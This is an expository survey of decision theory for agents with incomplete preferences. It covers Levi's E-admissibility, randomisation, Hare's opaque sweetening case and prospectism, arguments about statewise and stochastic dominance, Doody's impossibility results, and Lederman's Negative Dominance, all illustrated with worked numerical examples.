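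Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with imprecise beliefs in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. An agent's probabilities for an event run from 0.25 to 0.75. Bet f pays one unit of utility if the event occurs, g pays one unit if it doesn't, and h pays 0.4 either way. All three bets are maximal, but h is not E-admissible, because at every probability either f or g has an expected value of at least 0.5. Maximin compares the bets' lowest expected values and selects only h, whose lowest is 0.4, against 0.25 for f and g. Levi writes in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* that "Maximiners mandate what maximalists allow", and his own test, E-admissibility, forbids choosing h.

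We also have to decide whether an option passes if it is best only on an average of the agent's functions. Suppose a restaurant W also serves both kinds of food, but well enough to score 6 on each function. W is best on neither, since X or Y scores 10 on each. But on an equally weighted average, W scores 6 while X and Y score 5. Adding averages to Klaus's set of two functions doesn't change the preferences it represents, so his preferences alone don't determine whether W passes. Levi requires sets of probability functions to include all averages of their members. If we treat utilities in the same way, W passes and Z still fails. The test then needs no normalisation either, because rescaling one function changes the weights at which an option is best, but not whether such weights exist.

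Z and W show how Levi's test differs from maximality. Both come second on each function, and Klaus has no preference between either of them and X or Y. Comparing the restaurants in pairs therefore can't explain why W passes and Z fails. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi uses the idea of a "second worst" option to argue that pairwise comparisons can't always settle a choice.

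Ties cause a small problem. Suppose another vegetarian restaurant is worth (10, 3). Klaus prefers it to X, which is worth (10, 0), but X ties for best on the vegetarian function, so it counts as E-admissible. We can avoid this by using only functions that respect all his strict preferences, which here means functions that give both tastes some weight.

### What a coin toss changes

If Klaus tosses a fair coin between X and Y, the result is worth (5, 5), which is better than Z on both functions. A biased coin also works, as long as the chance of X is between 40% and 60%. So if Klaus can randomise, Z isn't even maximal.

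A menu is *convex* if it includes every randomisation between its members. On a convex menu, the two tests generally agree. To see why, we can plot each option as a point, with its value on one function along the horizontal axis and its value on the other along the vertical axis. An option that nothing on the menu beats on both functions must lie on the upper-right edge. Because a convex menu has no dents or holes, we can draw a straight line through that option with the whole menu on or below the line. The slope of the line gives the weights on which the option is best. For mixtures of X and Y, the line runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so the weights are equal, and Z lies below the line.

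Schervish and colleagues credit this result to Peter Walley for closed sets of probabilities, which include their boundaries. Evren proves a version for sets of utility functions, where an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Schervish and colleagues show that the result can fail when a set of probabilities is not closed. In their example, which has three bets and a set missing part of its boundary, one bet is maximal even when the agent can randomise, but it is not best on any probability function in the set. Adding one missing function, on which the three bets tie, makes this bet E-admissible without changing the agent's preference between any two options.

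In *Justifiable choice*, Heller (2012) proposes that people should choose an option only if it would still be maximal if they could randomise. Evren shows that for preferences like those in his theorem, this rule amounts to Levi's test. An agent who can always randomise therefore has a reason to use Levi's test even if she thinks maximality is all that rationality requires.

Levi's test is harder to defend when Klaus can't randomise, because the coin toss is the only option he prefers to Z. Levi would say that no permitted way of weighing the guest's possible tastes supports Z. A defender of maximality can reply that Klaus doesn't have to adopt any one weighting, and that Z at least guarantees the guest a tolerable dinner. Without a coin, the defender seems to have the stronger argument. One can also question whether Klaus should prefer the coin toss to Z, since he prefers neither X nor Y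 to Z.

### When several options pass

Both tests can leave more than one option. In a single choice, Klaus may then pick X or Y arbitrarily. Neither test requires him to toss a coin, because he doesn't prefer the toss to X or to Y. Danan (2010) shows in *Randomization vs. selection* that someone who systematically randomises between options she can't compare may lose money over a series of choices, and that she can avoid this by deliberately selecting one of them. She loses nothing by randomising when she is indifferent between the options. Picking may also be less arbitrary than it feels. Heller suggests that irrelevant information can lead people to settle on one justification among several, so a restaurant's advertisement might determine which option Klaus books.

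He could also put off the decision, as people in some experiments paid to do. If waiting has a drawback and he will learn nothing, he has no reason to wait, because he could make the same choice now and avoid the drawback. If he can find out what the guest eats by emailing her, waiting may be better on both functions, and then he is required to wait. The requirement comes from the value of the information, since a gap in his preferences doesn't by itself require him to defer.

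Levi allows a second criterion, *security*, which compares the worst cases of the options that pass the first. Daniel Ellsberg's example shows how it works. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
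|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |

In each choice, both bets are E-admissible, and security selects the one that people usually choose. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, finds such a two-step rule very plausible but questions Levi's view that the second step is just an innocuous way to break ties. The example gives some reason to doubt that view, because the two choices differ only in that yellow loses in one and wins in the other, whichever bet the person takes. By the sure-thing principle, that difference shouldn't reverse her preference. Security therefore leads to a pattern of choices that expected utility theory forbids, although E-admissibility alone permits people to bet consistently on black in both.

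Security is also harder to apply to tastes than to beliefs. In the urn, every number is a chance of winning the same prize. When the numbers come from different utility functions, the worst case depends on where we put each function's zero, as it does with maximin. In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin measure how large a set of probability functions makes an option best. A similar problem arises if we apply this measure to weights on utility functions. X is best when vegetarian food has a weight of at least ½. If we double the meat function's values, the weight has to be at least ⅔, so X seems to have less support although Klaus's preferences are the same. An agent may adopt a second criterion, but her incomplete preferences don't require her to adopt one or determine which one she should use.

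Ruth Chang thinks that options like law and music are on a par, and she offers a different way to choose between them. In her article *Hard Choices*, she argues that recognising such cases should change how we understand rational agency. A summary from the University of Oxford gives the example of choosing between two partners, witty Andy and kind Bertie, when wit and kindness can't be ranked objectively. By committing herself to wit, a person can create a new reason to choose Andy. In the interview *how to think rationally*, Chang describes this as a capacity, which suggests that people may commit themselves but don't have to.

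A student who commits to music drops the utility functions on which law is better. Z fails Levi's test because no function in Klaus's set makes it best, so he can't settle on Z just by narrowing the set. A harder question is whether wanting to commit can create a reason at all. If the student's only new reason is that she has committed herself, it is unclear why she couldn't cancel it the next day by committing to law.

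### Consistency between menus

Someone who always maximises one utility function makes consistent choices from different menus. Some of this consistency remains when her preferences are incomplete. In the table, menus are finite, preferences are transitive, and an option "passes" if the rule permits it.

| Condition | One utility function | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| An option that passes still passes when others are removed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
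| Removing only options that fail changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An option that passes against each alternative separately passes against all of them together | Yes | Yes | No |
| If two options pass on a small menu, then on a larger one both pass or both fail | Yes | No | No |

The student's choice between careers violates the last condition. Law and Music both pass when they are the only options, but when Law+ is added, Law fails and Music still passes. Anyone who insists on the condition in effect requires preferences to be complete.

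Z violates the condition about separate comparisons. It beats X on the meat function (4 against 0) and Y on the vegetarian function, but when all three are available, it is best on neither function. This failure is easier to accept because Klaus can approve of Z in both separate comparisons only by assuming that the guest prefers meat in one and vegetarian food in the other.

Maximality has a less attractive inconsistency. Suppose X and Y each open a second branch with a cover charge that lowers utility by one unit, so the new branches are worth (9, −1) and (−1, 9). Neither is maximal, since Klaus prefers each original restaurant to its expensive branch. But a coin toss between the two expensive branches is worth (4, 4), which is maximal if he can't also toss a coin between X and Y. Mixing two options he should reject has therefore produced an acceptable one. As Schervish and colleagues point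 out, this can't happen with E-admissibility. On any one utility function, a mixture is never worth more than the better of its two parts, so if neither part is best on any function, the mixture isn't either.

Heller derives a rule like Levi's from choices rather than from a given set of functions. One option is inferior to another if people never choose it when they could get the other, either directly or by randomising. Under Heller's axiom, people may choose any option that isn't inferior to another they could get in either of these ways. When this axiom replaces the usual consistency requirement and the other standard axioms hold, people choose exactly the options that are best on some function in a unique convex set.

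### Whether permitting several options gives guidance

In an interview with 3:AM Magazine, Chang says that if options are incomparable, "practical reason breaks down", because we have no justification for choosing one over another. All we can do is "plump" for one. A theory that permits either career therefore seems to give the student no help in deciding.

The theory still rules out some choices. She mustn't take the original legal job when the better-paid one is available, and Klaus mustn't book Z if he can toss a coin. Complete preferences don't always single out one option either, since two options can tie for best. Levi (1986) argues that a rational act only has to be admissible, not optimal. Klaus can also defend booking X by showing that one permitted way of weighing the guest's tastes makes it best, even though he can't show that it is better than Y.

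The theory excludes most options when the functions in the agent's set agree about most things, but very few when they disagree about nearly everything, even if the stakes are high. We could always get a single answer by picking one function, but if nothing in the agent's values or beliefs favours that function, the answer is as arbitrary as picking an option directly.

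## Choosing between gambles whose prizes cannot be ranked

Picking arbitrarily seems harmless when you can see two options but can't rank them. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) asked how you should choose when you also don't know which option you are picking.

Suppose, as Doody does in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, that you have a preferential gap between a skiing holiday in the Alps (A) and a beach holiday (B). Call the same holidays with an extra dollar A+ and B+. You prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, but a dollar is too little to give you a preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. Out of your sight, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which holiday voucher goes in the left-hand box and which in the right, adds a dollar to the right-hand box, and closes both.

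| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A | B |
| Right | B+ | A+ |

You may obviously take the right box. Stochastic dominance rules out taking the left one, because the right box gives you the same chances of better prizes, with an even chance of A+ instead of A and an even chance of B+ instead of B. But another principle, *statewise maximality*, permits either box. On this principle, you can rationally not prefer one gamble to another if, in every state, you can rationally not prefer its prize to the other's. On heads, you don't prefer B+ in the right box to A in the left, and on tails, you don't prefer A+ in the right box to B in the left.

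These principles can't conflict when preferences are complete. If you didn't prefer the right box's prize in any state, then by completeness the left box's prize would be at least as good in every state, so the right box couldn't stochastically dominate the left box.

The problem doesn't show up in von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, where "A on heads, B on tails" and "B on heads, A on tails" are the same lottery. By independence, the sweetened version is then better, and it ranks higher in every multi-utility representation. Hare's case raises the question of whether it is safe to ignore which prize goes with which side of the coin.

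### Prospectism

Hare cautiously favours a theory he calls *prospectism*. A coherent completion of your preferences is a complete ranking that keeps all the preferences you have and fills in the gaps. Like Levi's test, prospectism permits an option if and only if it comes out best at least once, here by having the highest expected utility on some completion. Some completions rank A above B and others rank B above A, but they all rank A+ above A and B+ above B. So for any utility function u that represents one of them,

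EU(right) − EU(left) = ½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)] > 0,

and you must take the right box.

Hare gives two arguments for this verdict. The first is that the dollar gives you a reason to take the right box rather than the left, and you have no reason to take the left rather than the right, because any holiday that might be in the left box might just as well be in the right. The second uses a game with one box. A coin toss decides whether it contains A or B, and you can take it with or without a dollar. You should clearly take the dollar. In both games you choose between an even chance of A+ or B+ and an even chance of A or B. If those chances alone determine what you may do, you must take the right box in the original game too.

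Hare also describes a rival theory, *deferentialism*, which lets you adopt the attitude you would have if you could see inside the boxes. If you could, you would have no preference between them, so you may take either.

### The case for permitting either box

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) call an action competitive if, in every state, its result is not worse than that of any alternative. Their principle of *Competitiveness* says that competitive actions are always permissible. Both boxes are competitive in Hare's case. In the single-box game, leaving the dollar behind is not competitive, because the result is worse whichever holiday is in the box. The two games therefore differ in which actions are competitive, even though the chances are the same.

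They also question the analogy by changing the odds. Suppose the skiing voucher goes in the right box only if a die lands on six. In a single-box game with the same die, you should still take the dollar. But with two boxes, prospectism permits either one, because the left box probably contains the skiing voucher and some of your utility functions rank skiing far above the beach. Suppose your utility functions put the difference between the holidays anywhere from $100 in favour of skiing to $100 in favour of the beach. Prospectism then requires the right box only if its chance of containing the skiing voucher is between 49.5% and 50.5%. A prospectist can reply that this is the right result, because at other odds one box gives you a better chance of skiing, which is the kind of reason that is missing when the odds are even.

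Their objection to Hare's argument from reasons uses another pair of boxes. Your house has burnt down, and a charity offers you a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. You can't rank the two vouchers. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box, and the right box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the charity adds a suit to both boxes.

| Box | Heads | Tails |
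|---|---|---|
| Left | Casual voucher and a suit | Suit voucher |
| Right | Suit voucher, a suit and $1 | Casual voucher and $1 |

You want the casual voucher with a suit far more than anything that includes the suit voucher, so you should take the left box. But counting each item separately favors the right box, because both boxes give you an even chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box gives you a dollar. Bales and colleagues conclude that reasons must concern whole outcomes. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine stochastic dominance, which already compares whole outcomes. The right box doesn't dominate here, because only the left box offers a chance of anything as good as the casual voucher with a suit.

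Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends taking the left box by asking what expected value is for. In her example, you must deliver a cash donation by car to either a free meals programme or a school arts programme, and the two donations are on a par in Ruth Chang's sense. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but you can't remember which is which. If you drive east, you can also give a lift to a man with a heavy suitcase. Driving east has the higher expected value on every value function, but Schoenfield argues that you may go west.

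Her principle, *LINK*, is that if you are rationally certain that neither of two options will bring about more value than the other, you aren't required to choose either one in particular. We care about expected value only because it helps us get what is actually valuable. She writes that a theory has "an expected-value fetish" if it requires you to maximise expected value when you know that this won't produce a better outcome. She compares it to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale when neither is healthier. Many people feel that you should help the man with the suitcase, but Schoenfield suggests that driving west might be permissible even if it shows bad character.

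LINK applies only if neither outcome is better. Suppose instead that John Broome is right, and it is only vague which outcome is better. On every acceptable precise ranking, the right box has the better prize on at least one side of the coin. If A is better than B+, for example, then A+ is better than B, so the right box does better on tails. You therefore can't be certain that the right box won't give you a better prize. Schoenfield thinks a similar problem remains, because you know that neither option is *determinately* better. But that is a weaker reason for indifference to the dollar than knowing that neither is better.

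In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody also defends prospectism against LINK by imagining that you have to explain your choice. If you took the right box, you can say you were sure of getting a dollar. If you took the left, you can't cite the chance of skiing, the chance of the beach, or the certainty of doing no worse, because the right box offers all three too. Someone who thinks rationality requires doing what you have most reason to do can therefore reject LINK.

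### Swapping prizes between states

Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that we should follow stochastic dominance even when we can't compare the prizes. In *Incommensurability Meets Risk* (2022), Wlodek Rabinowicz defends a similar view, on which swapping prizes between equally probable states makes no difference. On this view, you should be indifferent between the left box and its mirror image, which gives B on heads and A on tails. The right box is better than the mirror image whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it is also better than the left box.

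Comparing options state by state can go badly wrong, which is one reason to think that the states don't matter in themselves. If you hear an air-raid siren, you will either die in the raid or survive, and in both cases you would rather not be in an uncomfortable shelter. You should still shelter, because it lowers your chance of dying. Bales and colleagues therefore restrict Competitiveness to cases in which your choice doesn't affect the probabilities. That restriction suggests that state-by-state comparison works only because it compares equal chances. But defenders of state-by-state comparison can reply that only one state is actual, and that you will have to live with the prize your box gives you in that state.

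### The argument from full information

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, try to break this deadlock. They first examine an argument for statewise maximality, which in Hare's case runs as follows:

1. You can be rationally certain that, with full information, you wouldn't prefer the right box.
2. If you can be certain of this, you may lack that preference now.
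3. So you needn't prefer the right box.

They accept the first premise, as long as information doesn't change your preferences between the holidays, but reject the second. One defence of the second premise is that you may always defer to your better-informed self. But suppose that one gamble gives you A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives you the reverse. You should be indifferent between them now, but your informed self will know which gamble gives the extra dollar and prefer it. Limiting deference to positive attitudes doesn't help, because that preference is a positive attitude, and your informed self is certain to have it for one gamble or the other.

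We could instead defer only to attitudes that settle what to choose. But if you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, your informed self is certain to prefer one of the bets to not betting. You may still be required not to bet, for instance if both bets cost too much. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that deferring to a lack of preference needs some special reason.

The other defence of the second premise is that only final outcomes ultimately matter, and the right box is certain not to give you an outcome you prefer. To apply this idea more generally, we could add up how much better each gamble does in each state, weighted by probability, and count a state as neutral if you prefer neither prize. But this also supports a *strict* statewise principle. If you never prefer the second gamble's prize, and you prefer the first gamble's prize in some state, you must prefer the first gamble.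 Consider three equally probable states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

You prefer G₁'s prize to G₂'s in state 1 and have gaps in the other two states, so the strict principle requires you to prefer G₁ to G₂. It likewise requires you to prefer G₂ to G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of state 3. Your preferences then form a cycle, although all three gambles give you the same chances of the same prizes. Bales and colleagues' *Strong Competitiveness*, a principle they find plausible but don't rely on, leads to the same cycle if you compare the gambles two at a time. Competitiveness avoids the cycle because it only permits choices and doesn't require any preferences.

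Francis and Gustafsson think the mistake is to treat a gap as neutral, since you can have strong reasons on both sides of it. In their example, law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. The left box makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails, while the right box does the reverse and adds a dollar. Suppose lawyers earn $50,000 more. The left box pays $49,999 more on heads, and the right box pays $50,001 more on tails. Fulfilment favours the right box on heads and the left box on tails by the same amount. Overall, fulfilment favours neither and money favours the right box. (They use the same idea against Negative Dominance, with an example about a job offer.)

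Defenders of Competitiveness can object that this weighs a difference on heads against a difference on tails, the kind of comparison they reject. Francis and Gustafsson's next argument is harder for these defenders to answer.

### The coin-flip-indifference argument

You are *coin-flip indifferent* between two prizes if you don't care which one you get in which of two equally probable states. The argument assumes transitivity, Savage's sure-thing principle, and *Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference*, the principle that you are coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if one is at least as good as the other in every respect you care about.

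Let C be something worse than both A and B in every respect. In Francis and Gustafsson's example, A is an apple, B is an orange and C is poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally probable states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | A | B | C |
| H₂ | C | B | A |
| H₃ | B | C | A |
| H₄ | B | A | C |

1. You are coin-flip indifferent between A and C, and between B and C, because C is worse in every respect.
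2. H₁ and H₂ both give B in state 2 and swap A and C in the other states. By the sure-thing principle, you are indifferent between them.
3. H₂ and H₃ both give A in state 3 and swap B and C elsewhere, so you are indifferent between them too.
4. H₃ and H₄ both give B in state 1 and swap A and C elsewhere, so you are also indifferent between these.
5. By transitivity, you are indifferent between H₁ and H₄.
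6. H₁ and H₄ both give C in state 3. By the sure-thing principle, we can ignore that state, so you are coin-flip indifferent between A and B.
7. You are therefore indifferent between the left box and its mirror image. You prefer the right box to the mirror image because it is better on both sides of the coin. By transitivity, you prefer the right box to the left.

Francis and Gustafsson expect critics to deny Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference because it resembles the principle they are defending. They reply that Hare's case casts doubt on stochastic dominance only when there are gaps in the ranking of prizes, whereas this premise applies only when there are none. They add that without the premise, we would have to give up almost all reasoning from chances. They also deny that the premise lets us rank A and B by how much better each is than C. Apples and oranges may both be better than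 poison even if no single scale measures both differences.

But defenders of Competitiveness don't need to reject this premise. They can accept all three indifferences, because no state in steps 2 to 4 requires comparing A with B. The gaps appear only when we compare H₁ with H₄, so defenders should deny transitivity. They could instead reject the sure-thing principle, as people with Allais's preferences do, but nothing in Hare's case gives them a reason to.

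### Doody's impossibility results

Under the *Never Worse Principle*, you shouldn't prefer one option to another if the other never does worse. Doody (2019) similarly argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle violates transitivity.

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody sets out the argument with two buttons. If you push button A, you get prize A on heads; otherwise, you get it on tails. If you push button B, you get prize B on tails; otherwise, you get it on heads.

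| Buttons pushed | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | B | A |
| Only A | A and B | Nothing |
| Both | A | B |

If you push only button A, you gain holiday A on heads and lose it on tails, compared with pushing neither button. If you then push button B as well, you lose holiday B on heads and gain it on tails. Doody uses a principle called *Orthogonal Equipoise*, which says that you should be indifferent if no state contains a gap and the possible gains and losses balance when weighted by probability. So if neither holiday affects the value of the other, you should be indifferent to each change. By transitivity, you should be indifferent between pushing both buttons and pushing neither. Adding a dollar to either option should then make you prefer it, although neither option's prize is better on either side of the coin.

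Intransitive preferences and incomplete preferences both expose you to money pumps, but Doody argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness. Peterson (2015) shows in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* that prospectism also permits a series of choices that you know in advance will lead to a sure loss.

Someone might keep transitivity and replace the Never Worse Principle with a weaker one, on which you aren't required to prefer an option if the alternative never does worse and has more than a 50% chance of doing better. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody shows that even this weaker principle conflicts with transitivity, Orthogonal Equipoise and ordinary dominance. Suppose one of the boxes is sweetened with an extra $20. You can pay $2.50 to get the sweetened box for certain, or roll a die. If the die lands on 1, you get the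 unsweetened box, and otherwise you get the sweetened one for free. The middle two rows are extra options that connect these choices.

| Option | Heads, die 1 | Heads, die 2–6 | Tails, die 1 | Tails, die 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Other box plus $17 | B + $17 | B + $17 | A + $17 | A + $17 |
| Other box plus a bet | B | B + $20.25 | A | A + $20.25 |
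| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

By the button argument, paying is better than the other box plus $17, because paying gives the same chances of each holiday and 50 cents more. The $17 is better than the bet if you value money at its expected amount, since five-sixths of $20.25 is about $16.88. By another version of the button argument, the bet is better than rolling, because the bet gives the same chances of each holiday and 25 cents more when the die lands on 2 to 6. By transitivity, you must prefer paying to rolling. But rolling never does worse than paying, and it gives you a five-in-six chance of the same holiday and $2.50 more.

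This case is harder for prospectism than the original boxes, because the forbidden option will now probably get you something you prefer, which is a reason to choose it. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody objects that prospectism gives this reason no weight. If we lower the bet to $20, the other box plus the bet has exactly the same chances as rolling, so prospectism treats the two alike. But only rolling can get you something you prefer to what paying would have got you. The other box plus the bet always gets you the other holiday, which you can't compare with what paying would have got you.

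One possible compromise requires taking the right box in Hare's case but permits rolling the die. Doody finds that this has odd results. Suppose the right box has an extra $20, and you can add to the left box either a dollar or a lottery ticket that you value at less than a dollar. The compromise forbids choosing the left box with the dollar, because that box can't do better than the right one. But it permits choosing the left box with the ticket, because the ticket might win. The less valuable addition therefore makes the left box more acceptable.

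Doody thinks the most promising options are to give up transitivity or to accept that you may have to prefer an option that is certain not to do better and will probably do worse. The second seems easier to accept. A high chance of doing better is often a poor reason to choose a gamble, since a small but likely gain may not be worth the risk of a large loss. The die case is uncomfortable because its unlikely result is a holiday you can't compare with the one you would have had, rather than a loss.

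## Whether a gamble can be better when none of its prizes is

In Hare's case, you prefer each prize in the right box to one of the prizes in the left box, but the two are never the prizes for the same coin result. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2024) describes a gamble that seems worth taking although the agent prefers none of its prizes to what she already has.

Mira has five marbles and five matchsticks, and she likes to have more of either. She would give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. But if someone offers her four matchsticks in exchange for two of her marbles, she has a preferential gap between the trade and what she has, and the gap remains even if the offer rises to five matchsticks. She also has a gap when the offer is four marbles for two of her matchsticks. For small numbers, she values each item linearly, so each extra marble is worth as much to her as the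 last. She is also neutral about risk.

Now someone offers her a coin toss, which Lederman calls the Hard Game. On heads, she gets four matchsticks and gives up two marbles. On tails, she gets four marbles and gives up two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, since ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1, and she would gladly accept one of each for certain. Should she prefer the Hard Game to keeping what she has?

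### Two conflicting answers

A gamble can be better than an alternative even when none of its prizes is, if a set of utility functions represents Mira's preferences. Suppose the set contains two functions. One gives each matchstick a weight of 3 and each marble a weight of 1, and the other reverses the weights.

| Option | Weights 3 and 1 | Weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what she has | 0 | 0 |
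| Gain 4 matchsticks, lose 2 marbles | 10 | −2 |
| Lose 2 matchsticks, gain 4 marbles | −2 | 10 |
| Hard Game | 4 | 4 |
| Gain 1 of each for certain | 4 | 4 |

Each trade ranks above keeping what she has on only one of the two functions, but the Hard Game ranks above it on both. Klaus likewise preferred a coin toss between restaurants X and Y to Z, although he preferred neither X nor Y to Z.

These preferences violate *Negative Dominance*, the principle that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if she prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second. The principle is hard to deny when preferences are complete, because an agent who prefers no prize of the first lottery to any prize of the second must then consider every prize of the second at least as good as every prize of the first. It would be absurd for her to prefer the first lottery.

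Lederman argues that the principle is just as plausible when there are gaps. Some people enjoy tossing coins or would pay to avoid a decision, but Mira doesn't care about either. She can prefer a gamble only because of its prizes, and she prefers neither prize of the Hard Game to what she has. Suppose we first let her choose between the two trades and keeping what she has, and she has no preference. We then withdraw the offer and pick one of the trades for her by tossing a coin. It would be strange if she now clearly preferred this to keeping what she has.

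### From a four-sided die to the Hard Game

Lederman shows that refusing to average over prizes that differ in both marbles and matchsticks isn't enough to avoid the problem. He assumes only that if a gamble's prizes all include the same number of marbles, or all include the same number of matchsticks, Mira is indifferent between the gamble and getting its average prize for certain. He calls this assumption *Unidimensional Expectations*, and it is little more than a definition of valuing each item linearly and being neutral about risk.

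The derivation uses a fair four-sided die and an improved version of it:

| Roll | Original die | Improved die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain 4 matchsticks | Gain 4 matchsticks |
| 2 | Lose 4 matchsticks | Lose 4 matchsticks, gain 4 marbles |
| 3 | Gain 4 marbles | Gain 4 marbles |
| 4 | Lose 4 marbles | Lose 4 marbles, gain 4 matchsticks |

1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and a coin toss for four matchsticks, which she wins on one side and loses on the other. The same is true of a coin toss for four marbles.
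2. The original die is an even mixture of these two coin tosses. By independence, she is indifferent between the die and what she has.
3. The improved die adds four marbles to the prize for a 2 and four matchsticks to the prize for a 4. She prefers it to the original die, so by transitivity she prefers it to what she has.
4. On the improved die, a 2 or a 3 gives her four marbles and an even chance of losing four matchsticks or none. She is indifferent between this and gaining four marbles for two matchsticks. Likewise, a 1 or a 4 is as good as gaining four matchsticks for two marbles.
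5. By independence, she is indifferent between the improved die and an even chance of these two trades, which is the Hard Game.
6. By transitivity, she prefers the Hard Game to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

The numbers make the argument easy to follow, but it doesn't depend on linear values or risk neutrality. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman proves the conflict from much weaker assumptions. Roughly, each gamble on a single item must be exactly as good as some sure amount between its best and worst prizes, and each amount between two others must be exactly as good as some gamble with those two as prizes. Mira could therefore value each extra marble less than the one before. The argument does require her to have gaps both when she gives up marbles and when she gives up matchsticks. Lederman thinks this is very plausible for anyone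 whose gaps come from weighing one kind of thing against another.

An agent can satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance if she has few enough preferences between gambles. Lederman's example is an agent whose set of utility functions contains every function that never falls as she gets more marbles or matchsticks. On some of these functions, losing one matchstick lowers utility by more than winning a hundred raises it, so she can't prefer a coin toss between winning a hundred matchsticks and losing one to keeping what she has. Such preferences are at best rationally permissible, and it would be odd to require them of everyone whose preferences have gaps.

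### A theory without independence

Lederman also builds a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. Its main rule, *Good Expectations*, lets Mira value a gamble at its average only if she can rank every pair of its prizes. To see the difference this makes, compare the Hard Game with what Lederman calls the Easy Game:

| Game | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gain 4 of each | Lose 2 of each | Gain 1 of each |
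| Hard | Gain 4 matchsticks, lose 2 marbles | Lose 2 matchsticks, gain 4 marbles | Gain 1 of each |

She prefers the Easy Game's heads prize to its tails prize, so the rule applies, and she prefers the game to what she has. She can't rank the Hard Game's prizes, so the rule doesn't apply and she may keep what she has. Lederman thinks this is the right result, because the average doesn't reflect that in the Hard Game she gains one item only by losing the other.

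The theory also includes stochastic dominance, so it requires you to take the right box in Hare's case. Lederman proves that Good Expectations, stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance are consistent for an agent who can't rank any trade of one item for the other. The proof also covers Mira, who can rank some trades, if we describe each prize by its scores on her two functions instead of by its marbles and matchsticks.

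Statewise maximality, which permits either box, therefore implies Negative Dominance but isn't implied by it. Lederman adds a new objection to statewise maximality. Suppose that in one gamble Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, while in another she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. The first gamble averages zero and the second averages a gain of one marble, so by Unidimensional Expectations she prefers the second. But she has a gap between the two prizes whichever way the coin lands, so statewise maximality permits her to take the first. Each gamble involves only one kind of item, and the argument doesn't use independence.

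Giving up independence has its own drawbacks. In the die argument, steps 2 and 5 are both false on Lederman's theory. Mira is indifferent between what she has and each of two coin tosses, but not between what she has and a die that amounts to playing one toss or the other. She is also indifferent between each half of the improved die and the matching trade, but not between the whole die and the Hard Game. Rejecting just one of these steps would avoid the conflict. Lederman would prefer a theory that keeps step 2, but he doesn't know whether the principle he would use to keep it is consistent with his other rules.

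Lederman also has no explanation of why independence fails here. People with Allais's preferences violate it because of their attitude to risk, but Mira is neutral about risk. Those who defend such attitudes also usually say that the attitudes are permitted, not required. The theory is hard to apply, too. Lederman has found no formula for it that could replace a set of utility functions, and when Mira can't rank all of a gamble's prizes, she has little guidance except stochastic dominance.

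### The job offer

If Mira instead keeps independence, she needs a reason to prefer the Hard Game. Lederman thinks she would have to care about some feature of the gamble as a whole, since neither prize gives her such a reason. He calls this a "fetish", though he doesn't think every fetish is bad.

Francis and Gustafsson think that Negative Dominance is the fetishistic principle. Suppose you are offered a job with a choice of two pay packages. The plain package is $160,000 a year and 35 days' leave. The mystery package is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the plain one offers $10,000 and five days more than that average. If you value money and leave linearly, you would presumably prefer the plain package to the mystery package. But you might not prefer it to either of the packages the coin could give you.

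For example, suppose that your utility functions value a day's leave at anything from $1,000 to $4,000:

| Package | Total value at $1,000 a day | Total value at $4,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $160,000 and 35 days | $195,000 | $300,000 |
| $100,000 and 55 days | $155,000 | $320,000 |
| $200,000 and 5 days | $205,000 | $220,000 |
| Coin toss between the last two | $180,000 | $270,000 |

The plain package is better than the coin toss on both functions, but each of the coin's prizes is better than the plain package on one function. Your preference for the plain package therefore violates Negative Dominance.

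Francis and Gustafsson take your reasons for choosing a gamble to be the things you care about in its outcomes, here money and leave, as in their example of law and poetry. They don't count your overall preference for an outcome as a further reason. Negative Dominance requires you to care about that overall ranking for its own sake. On their view, Mira needs no reason to prefer the Hard Game beyond the fact that it offers her more matchsticks and more marbles on average.

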